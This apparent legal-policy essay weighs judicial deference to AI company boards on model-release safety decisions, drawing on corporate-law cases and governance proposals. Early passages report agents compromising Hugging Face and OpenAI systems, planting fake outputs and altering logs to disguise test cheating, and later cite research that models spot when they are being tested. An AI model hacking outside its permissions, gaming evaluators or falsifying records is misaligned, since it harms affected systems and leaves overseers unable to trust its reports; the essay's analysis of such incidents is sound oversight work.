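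But OpenAI had set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, although agents had used similar message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Greenblatt noted that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI also ruled out assessing how well its safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the attack. Those would be two of the main questions in California's suit.

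On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation* complained that OpenAI could redact the report and could refuse access next time if it disliked the findings. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Another reader pointed out that the investigators had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, though one of those models had played a small part in the attack. The investigators themselves disclosed that, in one case, the analysis model failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

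A court could remove most of these limits. The judge, not OpenAI, would choose the questions for an expert appointed under Rule 706, and the company could not edit the expert's answers. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Such logs would save a court's expert weeks of work.

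A voluntary report might not reach a federal jury. In the Musk case, Gonzalez Rogers excluded the findings of the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated Sam Altman's dismissal. She also excluded OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, partly because Musk's lawyers would have nobody from the attorney general's office to cross-examine. Anyone who wanted to rely on METR's findings would be wise to call the investigators as witnesses.

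### A trial over drug data

Akorn v. Fresenius is a good example of a judge deciding a technical question in detail. In April 2017 the German health-care company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. Akorn's business then collapsed, and anonymous letters accused it of breaking the rules on drug development and quality control. Fresenius investigated and pulled out a year after signing. Akorn asked the Court of Chancery to force Fresenius to complete the purchase.

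The rules at issue concerned data integrity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to be able to prove where their test data came from. The data must be attributable to a particular person, legible, recorded at the time, original and accurate. Computer systems must restrict who can change the data, and companies must record who used laboratory equipment, when and why.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held a five-day trial in the Akorn-Fresenius case in July 2018, after the lawyers had prepared for only eleven weeks. The lawyers gave him 1,892 exhibits and testimony from 54 depositions, including 14 of experts. Seven experts also testified in court. At the closing arguments in August, he told the companies that there was no clear winner "by any means", according to *Akorn-Fresenius trial judge says no clear winner* (Eichelberger, 2018).

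In October, Laster (2018) ruled in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* that Fresenius could terminate the merger, having found serious and pervasive problems with Akorn's data. One of Akorn's own experts acknowledged at trial that the company was not fully open with the FDA, and Laster called its presentation to the agency misleading. He also had to forecast the financial effect of the problems, which he estimated would cost Akorn about $900 million in value, or 21% of what its shares were worth under the deal.

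Akorn complained on appeal that the trial judge had believed the wrong experts. It objected that he relied on a four-page report by one of Fresenius's experts and ignored a 19-page rebuttal, and that he trusted a consultant who spent only a few days at two Akorn sites over one who had worked with the company for months. A longer report isn't necessarily better argued, but a generalist judge can be impressed by the wrong witness. The Delaware Supreme Court (2018) upheld his decision in December, two days after the parties submitted the appeal.

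Laster had two advantages over a judge in an AI case. The FDA had already defined good data practices, so he could compare Akorn's laboratories with a standard. No comparable federal standard exists for testing AI models. He was also interpreting a contract, so the business judgment rule did not stop him from examining the merits. The case is therefore good evidence that a Chancery judge can assess technical facts, but it does not show that a judge would agree to do so in a suit against directors.

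Eleven weeks is very fast for a trial of that size, but it would be far too slow to stop the early release. A six-month delay would give an investor time for a full trial before the launch.

### How far AI safety experts agree

Judges can choose between experts more easily when most of the field agrees with one side. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) provides some evidence on how often AI safety researchers agree. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 safety research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

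At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion did not produce agreement by itself, since the rate afterwards was 49% across all levels of confidence. However, it was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, and 77% on the final set of 92 pairs, where one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

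The researchers usually had understandable reasons to disagree. In 23% of cases they expected different things of a technique or of future AI systems, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Cross-examination is quite good at exposing misreadings. Courts could also do what Australian judges often do, which is to have opposing experts meet before the trial, write down what they agree on, and then testify together.

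The study measured how often experts agreed about research proposals, not about whether a model is safe. Judging proposals is partly a matter of taste, and a commenter on LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each one. Experts would probably agree much more often on whether a model had produced working instructions for a particular cyberattack.

Whether two weeks of testing was enough is more like the questions in the study, because it depends on a prediction of what another six weeks would have found and on how much risk is acceptable. A safety researcher has no special authority on how much danger a hospital's patients should bear for the sake of an earlier launch. Judges and juries decide questions like that in ordinary negligence cases.

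Unlike a drug, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and the best models could tell them apart far better than chance. A good test result might therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave after release, and experts do not yet know how to correct for this.

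The agents in the July incident knew they were taking a test. They had read a paper about it and wrongly believed that the test's scorer would reject answers clearly obtained by cheating, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Greenblatt reported that more than 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, contained fake outputs that agents had planted. All the fakes his team saw were trials of the technique and were easy to spot. Agents also altered some logs, though the investigators did not see them change the records the transcripts came from.

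People were responsible for the unreliable data at Akorn, but at an AI company the model under test might falsify the results itself. A judge could sensibly ask whether the company kept its logs out of the model's reach, much as the FDA asks who can change a laboratory's files. She could also ask whether the safety team had warned the directors that the model seemed to recognise when it was being tested, and she could answer both questions without solving the scientific problem.

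### Checking the procedure or studying the substance

In the 1970s, judges reviewing the decisions of new environmental agencies argued about their own lack of technical knowledge. In Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), manufacturers of lead additives challenged a rule that reduced the lead in petrol. The evidence that lead from car exhausts endangered health was suggestive but incomplete. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule by five votes to four.

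Two judges in the majority disagreed about how courts should handle such cases. David Bazelon thought that a review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. He wanted courts to insist on a procedure that exposed an agency's reasoning to scientists and the public, who could find the mistakes. Harold Leventhal accepted that courts should show restraint, but he replied that Congress expected them to check the substance of agencies' decisions too, at least to catch unreasonable ones, and that judges must learn whatever technical background they needed.

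The Supreme Court largely ended Bazelon's approach for federal agencies in 1978, when it ruled that judges could not invent extra procedures for them. Corporate law takes a similar approach, though. A Delaware judge checks how directors informed themselves and normally does not review the substance of their decision. The important difference is that a board does not publish its reasoning, so outside scientists, whom Bazelon trusted to catch errors that judges would miss, cannot check it. The release reports required by SB 53 help somewhat, but the company writes them.

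Leventhal's point also applies to boards. A judge needs some technical understanding even to review the procedure a board followed. Suppose the safety team told the directors that a model had scored 20% on a hacking test. A judge cannot tell whether the directors were informed unless she knows roughly what 20% means and whether anyone explained it to them.

Supporters of deference can cite Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption. The Court wrote that judges must generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

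Predicting what a new AI model will do is certainly at the frontiers of science, but the Court distinguished predictions of that kind from simple findings of fact. Its reasoning would therefore not cover whether a board had read a report or a company had finished its tests. The Court was also deferring to an agency that had openly discussed the uncertainty and that Congress had chosen for the task, whereas Congress has given a company's directors no such assignment.

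Most directors aren't experts in AI either. They rely on the company's own specialists. In the early release, the directors overruled that advice, so a judge who wanted to defer to expertise would side with the safety team. A judge's lack of technical knowledge is a much better reason to defer to the directors in the costly delay, if they were following their experts' advice.

Even after hearing all the experts, a judge may not know who is right. Courts ordinarily handle this by ruling against the side with the burden of proof. If a hospital sued over the early release and could not show that two weeks of testing was unreasonable, it would lose, even though the judge had not deferred to the company. If the directors had a conflict of interest and had to prove that the release was fair, the same uncertainty would count against them.

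## Whether the reasons for deference hold for AI risks

Judges' lack of expertise is only one reason for deferring to directors. The other reasons mostly apply to investors, who chose to put money into the company and hoped to profit from its risks. In the early release, much of the danger falls on people who neither invested nor hoped to profit.

### The reasons in Joy v. North

Lawyers often take these reasons from Joy v. North (1982). Doris Joy, a minority stockholder in the Connecticut bank Citytrust, sued its chief executive, Nelson North, and others after the bank lost money on large loans to a property developer. In a passage reprinted in StudyBuddy Pro's *Joy v. North*, the federal appeals judge Ralph Winter wrote that a driver who misjudges a distance and injures a pedestrian will probably have to pay damages, but an executive who misjudges the economy or consumers' tastes will hardly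 ever have to pay for the company's losses.

Winter thought the difference made sense. Stockholders choose to buy shares, so they accept the risk of bad business judgment. Courts also struggle to reconstruct a quick decision years later, when a reasonable gamble can look like a wild guess. And stockholders profit from risk, so they would suffer if fear of lawsuits made directors too cautious. They can invest in many companies, so that gains in some offset losses in others.

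Many later writers add that directors know more about their business than a judge does. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, argued in 2004 that a court with power to review every business decision would end up making those decisions itself.

Winter also wrote that the business judgment rule "extends only as far as the reasons which justify its existence", and his court revived Joy's suit. If those reasons don't hold for AI risks, his sentence seems to give judges grounds to stop deferring.

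### A bet that pays only the stockholders

Suppose a company worth $900 billion can release a model early. There is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong and the company gains $20 billion, and a 1% chance that the model causes a catastrophe costing $5 trillion, including the company's entire value.

| | If nothing goes wrong (99%) | If there is a catastrophe (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
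| Stockholders | Gain $20 billion | Lose $900 billion | Gain $10.8 billion |
| Society as a whole | Gain $20 billion | Lose $5 trillion | Lose $30.2 billion |

Stockholders have a 99% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 1% chance of losing $900 billion, so on average they come out ahead by $10.8 billion ($19.8 billion minus $9 billion). Society has the same expected gain of $19.8 billion but an expected loss of $50 billion, which leaves it $30.2 billion worse off on average. The results differ because stockholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than their shares are worth.

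The release is a good bet for stockholders if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2.2%, but for society only if it is below about 0.4%. Nobody can measure such a risk precisely enough to be sure whether it is below either threshold, so directors could honestly disagree about it.

The example leaves out the benefits to customers, which could change the answer. If people outside the company would gain more than about $30.5 billion from having the model early, the release would be worth the risk to society even at 1%. A model that speeds up drug research might produce gains that large, but this is less likely when it is released only six weeks early and a rival is about to offer something similar.

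Suppose a stockholder sues to stop the release, and the directors cite the first row of the table as their defence. They informed themselves, they gain only as other stockholders do, and they expect to make the company $10.8 billion. Under the business judgment rule, they would win easily. The directors of a PBC would also have to consider the second row, but they could still approve the release. OpenAI's directors could not count the stockholders' gain at all.

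The victims could bring their own suits, in which the company would get no deference. But a company worth $900 billion cannot pay $5 trillion. In the first row, the stockholders already lose everything, so the threat of larger damages would not change their calculation. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

### Each reason when strangers bear the loss

A patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-enabled cyberattack did not agree to bear the risk of an AI company's bad judgment. Everyone arguably accepts some danger from new technology in return for its benefits, as people do with cars, but legislatures set the speed limits and carmakers have to meet federal safety standards.

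Diversification also works less well than Winter assumed. It protects an investor when companies fail for largely unrelated reasons, as when a bank lends to the wrong developer. An AI catastrophe could damage the hospitals, banks and power companies in the same portfolio. It could also harm people who own no shares, and diversification doesn't protect them.

Directors' superior knowledge is still a reason for deference, at least in part, because they can learn far more about their model than an outsider can. This offers a stockholder some reassurance, since directors who own shares gain and lose with her. The hospital has less reason to be reassured, because directors who know exactly how dangerous a model is may still find the release profitable.

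The experiments on judges suggest that hindsight can mislead them no matter who was hurt. But hindsight can also make reckless directors look good. In the example, 99 releases out of 100 go well, and the board seems bold and far-sighted. In the remaining case, the company goes bankrupt, and a suit against a few directors could recover almost none of its losses.

Review before the decision avoids both problems. Where possible, Hamermesh and Strine (2017) want impartial directors and, above all, disinterested stockholders to check a decision involving a conflict of interest before it is made, rather than have the government review it afterwards. OpenAI's safety committee could act as an impartial check on the early release, but a vote of disinterested stockholders would not, since they expect to gain $10.8 billion from the release and would probably approve it.

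Of the reasons for deference, the fear that liability will make boards too cautious depends most on whose interests count. Too much caution costs stockholders money, but people outside the company may welcome it, unless they are waiting for something the model could provide. The fear is also less justified than it was in 1982, before Delaware companies could adopt exculpation clauses, which limit directors' personal liability.

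Bainbridge's point applies regardless of who gets hurt. A judge who could veto any release would partly control the company's launch schedule. But the Food and Drug Administration has a veto over new drugs, and few people think it should lose that power. His argument is a stronger case against giving courts such a veto than against anyone having one.

Despite Winter's sentence, a judge would have little reason to drop the rule in a stockholder's suit over the early release, because the plaintiff chose to invest and can sell. The rule does not apply when outsiders sue under other law. Courts therefore defer mostly where the reasons for deference hold. The larger problem is that no duty requires an ordinary company's directors to take the second row of the table into account before they vote.

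### The stockholder who owned everything else

Directors would have to count more of that harm if they had a duty to protect their stockholders' other investments. James McRitchie's suit against Meta's directors relied on such a duty. Institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them had investments across the whole economy. McRitchie argued that directors who owe duties to "stockholders" must therefore consider how the company affects the economy as a whole.

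An index fund that owns 5% of the invented AI company illustrates his point. The early release raises the expected value of that stake by $540 million. But suppose that $2 trillion of the catastrophe's cost would fall on other listed companies, and that the fund owns 5% of each. Its expected loss on those shares is $1 billion. The release therefore leaves the fund $460 million worse off in expectation, and the fund would be right to oppose it despite the expected gain on its AI stock.

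In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the suit. He found the rule that directors serve stockholders as investors in that particular company so basic that no Delaware decision had needed to state it: "Fish don't talk about water." On this view, stockholders entrust their money to a company, and the directors' job is to make that investment grow. He traced the view back to the early nineteenth century and said he could not change it under Delaware Supreme Court precedent.

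McRitchie had suggested, as a compromise, that the new duty could start as a pilot programme for companies with an outsized effect on the economy. Frontier AI developers would be obvious candidates, but the programme would have been drastic even for a few companies. McRitchie argued that directors whose wealth was concentrated in Meta's stock had a conflict with diversified investors. They would therefore have had to prove the entire fairness of their decisions, which in practice meant proving that they had not harmed the economy. A judge who struggled to decide whether two weeks of testing was enough would find it even harder to decide whether a company had harmed the economy.

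Laster took the harm to outsiders seriously but doubted that a duty to portfolios was the right remedy. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warn that such a duty has "a dark side", because an investor who owns several competitors may want all of them to produce less and charge more. A fund with shares in Anthropic, Google and Meta might welcome a slower race between them, which could make AI safer, but it might also welcome higher prices. The duty would also leave out anyone who owns no shares. In the example, the catastrophe costs the AI company $900 billion and other listed companies $2 trillion, but the further $2.1 trillion of harm to everyone else would not count.

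Laster noted that Delaware law lets a company write a duty to diversified investors into its charter, but no frontier AI developer seems to have done so.

### Reviewing how a company makes safety decisions

Stavros Gadinis's "social business judgment standard" would leave the choice of safety policy to companies but let courts check whether they took expert advice, wrote down their reasons, assigned responsible officers and carried out audits. He also says in Fortune that companies should set these policies through a transparent process rather than case by case, and report the audits to a board committee independent and expert enough to act on them.

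This standard would help with the early release as described. If company policy required eight weeks of tests and the directors made an exception because a rival was about to launch, a judge could see that they had abandoned their own process. But if the directors had adopted a policy a year earlier that allowed two weeks whenever a competitor was close, and had consulted experts and written down their reasons, the release might pass. The standard would change the bet in the example only if the required process included an estimate of the harm to outsiders, and even then the board could read the estimate and go ahead.

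Requiring companies to follow a careful process could also produce paperwork without improving their decisions. After Van Gorkom, boards selling a company routinely bought an investment bank's opinion that the price was fair, and few critics think this made the prices much fairer. Employment law offers broader evidence. In a 2011 study of about a thousand federal discrimination decisions, the sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues found that, over several decades, judges had become more willing to treat an employer's anti-discrimination policies as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether the policies worked.

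PBCs already have a similar problem. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas 2026) includes an interview with Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia. Curtis worries that boards with several competing aims can always cite one of them to shield a decision from scrutiny. An AI company could cite a long safety policy in the same way, so a judge applying Gadinis's standard would need to check whether the company's safety process had ever changed a decision. If a company had put forty models through its safety review and delayed none of them, its directors should have to explain why.

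### A safety committee required by law

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), law professors Fan and Nguyen propose changing the board instead, by having state corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, commission regular audits and hold managers to the framework. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies it.

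Their model is the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, because the federal regulation they cite mainly requires companies to disclose whether they have such committees, while stock exchange rules make most of these committees compulsory. Audit committees also have a mixed record. A former Stanford accounting professor chaired Enron's when the company collapsed in 2001.

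A required committee would still do some good. It would give the safety team a fixed route for reporting its findings to the board, and a stockholder could later ask for the committee's minutes. Blue Bell had no such committee or reporting route. But OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees for safety, so the law would mostly affect other companies. As written, it covers only startups, so it would not apply to Google or Meta.

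The proposal also does not change directors' duties. Fan and Nguyen say the committee would prioritize safety "for the benefit of the shareholders". At an ordinary company, the three experts would owe the same duties as other directors, so they would face the same expected gain of $10.8 billion. They might well resist the release, but they would have no legal reason to treat a hospital's loss as equal to the company's. OpenAI's committee is stronger because it can stop a release and may consider only the mission.

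### Pressure that courts do not see

Neither proposal deals with people who can overrule a board without going to court. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review from 2025, takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They imagined a listed company that gives up some profit to behave well. A bidder offers a high price for its shares, planning to raise profits by behaving worse. Each small stockholder knows that his own shares won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so he sells even if he dislikes the plan. The company's managers expect such a bid and drop the good behaviour before it comes.

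The chapter argues that at AI companies the pressure comes instead from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also hold large financial stakes. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees were waiting to sell shares at a much higher price than before. The company's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. Microsoft was both an investor and the supplier of the computers OpenAI ran on, and Altman had told an interviewer that without them OpenAI's work would effectively stop. The chapter relies heavily on this one episode and describes its account of the crisis as partly speculation. But if the account is right, a judge who defers to an AI company's board may in effect be deferring to its engineers and suppliers.

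The chapter considers paying employees partly in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals over three years. This could work for failures that show up quickly, but it would do little about a danger that might appear in twenty years. A board that had drifted from the company's mission could also set easy goals. The chapter suggests an outside referee, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

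Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, is just as sceptical of unusual company structures, which he calls "very fragile". Outside guardians may lack the leverage to resist investors, and they usually know less about the technology than the founders. Limits on investors' profits, which OpenAI used until 2025, can even discourage safety work. In one of his examples, two people each own half of a startup worth $100 million, but one can never receive more than $50 million. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. The owner without a limit would gain $2.5 million on average, so she supports it. The other owner would gain nothing if the feature succeeds and lose $5 million if it fails, so she has a financial reason to oppose it.

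Weiss also thinks founders exaggerate how much ordinary corporate law hinders safety, since directors can usually justify safety decisions by saying that dangerous AI is bad for business. Investors can sometimes agree in advance not to sue over certain decisions, though such agreements do not cover intentional disloyalty. Venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway, because doing so would hurt their reputation with other founders. This protection weakens when a company lists its shares, because the law firms that represent public stockholders do not depend on founders' goodwill.

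### Closer review of the costly delay

Weiss's point about ordinary law matters because any stricter test for the early release could also apply to the costly delay. Suppose the six-month delay costs the company $5 billion, counting all the lost revenue as profit for simplicity, and cuts the chance of the same catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The delay spares stockholders an expected loss of $4.5 billion, which leaves them $500 million worse off. It spares society an expected loss of $25 billion, for a net gain of $20 billion after the $5 billion cost.

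If Delaware's judges stopped deferring but directors' duties stayed the same, a judge who accepted these numbers would have to rule against the delay at an ordinary company and uphold the early release, because the release benefits stockholders. Closer review would make both decisions worse for the public. Under the business judgment rule, the board can choose the delay and explain that a catastrophe would destroy the company, without having to prove that the odds were worth $5 billion.

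Reformers could avoid this by changing whose losses count before changing how closely judges review board decisions. Even then, the people most likely to sue would be stockholders complaining of a $5 billion loss. A process standard like Gadinis's is safer than a review of the merits, because a board that delays a model on its safety team's advice will usually have good records. But stockholders' lawyers would search those records for a missing expert or a skipped meeting, and cautious boards make mistakes too. Rules that apply only when a company shortens its tests or weakens its safeguards would avoid much of this danger.

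### Leaving the problem to legislatures

In McRitchie, Laster relied on articles that Leo Strine wrote while he was a judge. Strine argued that companies will pursue profit by every legal means, so people who want to protect workers or the environment should pass strong laws instead of inventing new duties for directors. A statute can require eight weeks of tests from every developer, so that none can use a rival's upcoming launch as an excuse for testing less. A regulator can hire its own testers and act before a release, even if no stockholder has a reason to sue.

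Delaware is also an odd place to make this policy for everyone, because it has only about a million people and companies that dislike its rules can reincorporate in Texas or Nevada. Kahan and Rock add that citizens who cannot agree on a solution as voters are unlikely to agree on one as stockholders.

Gadinis replies that Congress and the regulators are years behind and that in practice companies already write the rules. Strine has moved somewhat towards the reformers' position since leaving the bench. According to Laster's opinion, Strine wrote in 2021 that corporate power had made outside regulation harder to achieve, and he called for wider use of PBCs. The law so far supports both sides, since California and New York have passed AI safety laws but neither law sets a minimum testing period. Regulators also make mistakes, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it certified the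 737 MAX.

Corporate law can still make a statute more effective. If the company in the example had promised eight weeks of tests in its safety framework, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53 for breaking the promise, against an expected gain of $10.8 billion. Some scholars, most of them associated with the University of Chicago, have argued that managers may, or even should, break regulatory laws when the profit exceeds the penalty. Laster wrote that this argument "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". Directors who knowingly break the law for profit lose the protection of the business judgment rule, however small the penalty. A stockholder who learned of the plan in time could ask for an injunction without proving that the release was a bad bet.
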